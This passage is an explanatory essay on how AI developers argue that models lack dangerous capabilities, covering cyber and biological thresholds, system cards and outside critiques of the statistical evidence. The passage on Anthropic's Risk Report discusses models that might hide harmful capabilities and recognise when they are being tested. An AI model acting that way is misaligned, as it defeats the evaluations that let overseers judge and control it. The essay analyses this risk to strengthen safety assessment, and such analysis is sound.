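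By 2026 some models had become too capable for developers to argue that they lacked certain dangerous capabilities. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Under this standard, a developer has to treat the capability as present until it has good evidence otherwise. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group and released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's case for the public version is therefore about how the model behaves with safeguards, and no longer about what its weights make possible.

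Anthropic still claims that its models lack a certain level of capability with biological and chemical weapons. It distinguishes CB-1, the ability to meaningfully help make a known weapon, from CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, puts that model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic holds this judgement "with some uncertainty". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 on the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the CB-2 threshold.

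This is better evidence than a string of failures with no known cause. If testers have seen why a model can't replace an expert, they have some reason to expect it to fail on tasks they didn't set. But a weakness can disappear with better tools, or with a user who knows how to work around it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same extra biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, so it doesn't rely on the claim alone.

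The reasons given for the CB-2 judgement in the two cards' executive summaries all concern how the models performed, and none involves an analysis of weights or activations. On cyber-attacks, Anthropic writes that it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. This is the weakest kind of claim, since it means only that nobody has observed such capabilities.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misaligned models with another claim of absence, that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which broadly means the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. These limitations compound each other, because a model that was good at hiding its abilities and could tell when it was being tested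 would be the hardest to catch.

Anthropic asked teams of experts to work on difficult scientific problems with the help of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from the model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2.

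Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these cards in detail, agreed with that decision but doubted that the method would give warning before a model crossed the threshold. Each new model is only slightly better than the last, so each step looks small when the two are compared.

Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about a different threshold, for speeding up AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, then estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, but Mowshowitz considered the two close enough in ability that Anthropic could not confidently claim to be below the threshold. As in the laboratory trial, a best estimate below the threshold is weak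 evidence that a capability is absent when the range of plausible values extends well above it.

He also asked what result would have led Anthropic to declare that Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2. Unless a developer states this before testing, outsiders can't tell whether its tests were large enough to support the claim, because they have no value of $p_0$ to put into the formula.
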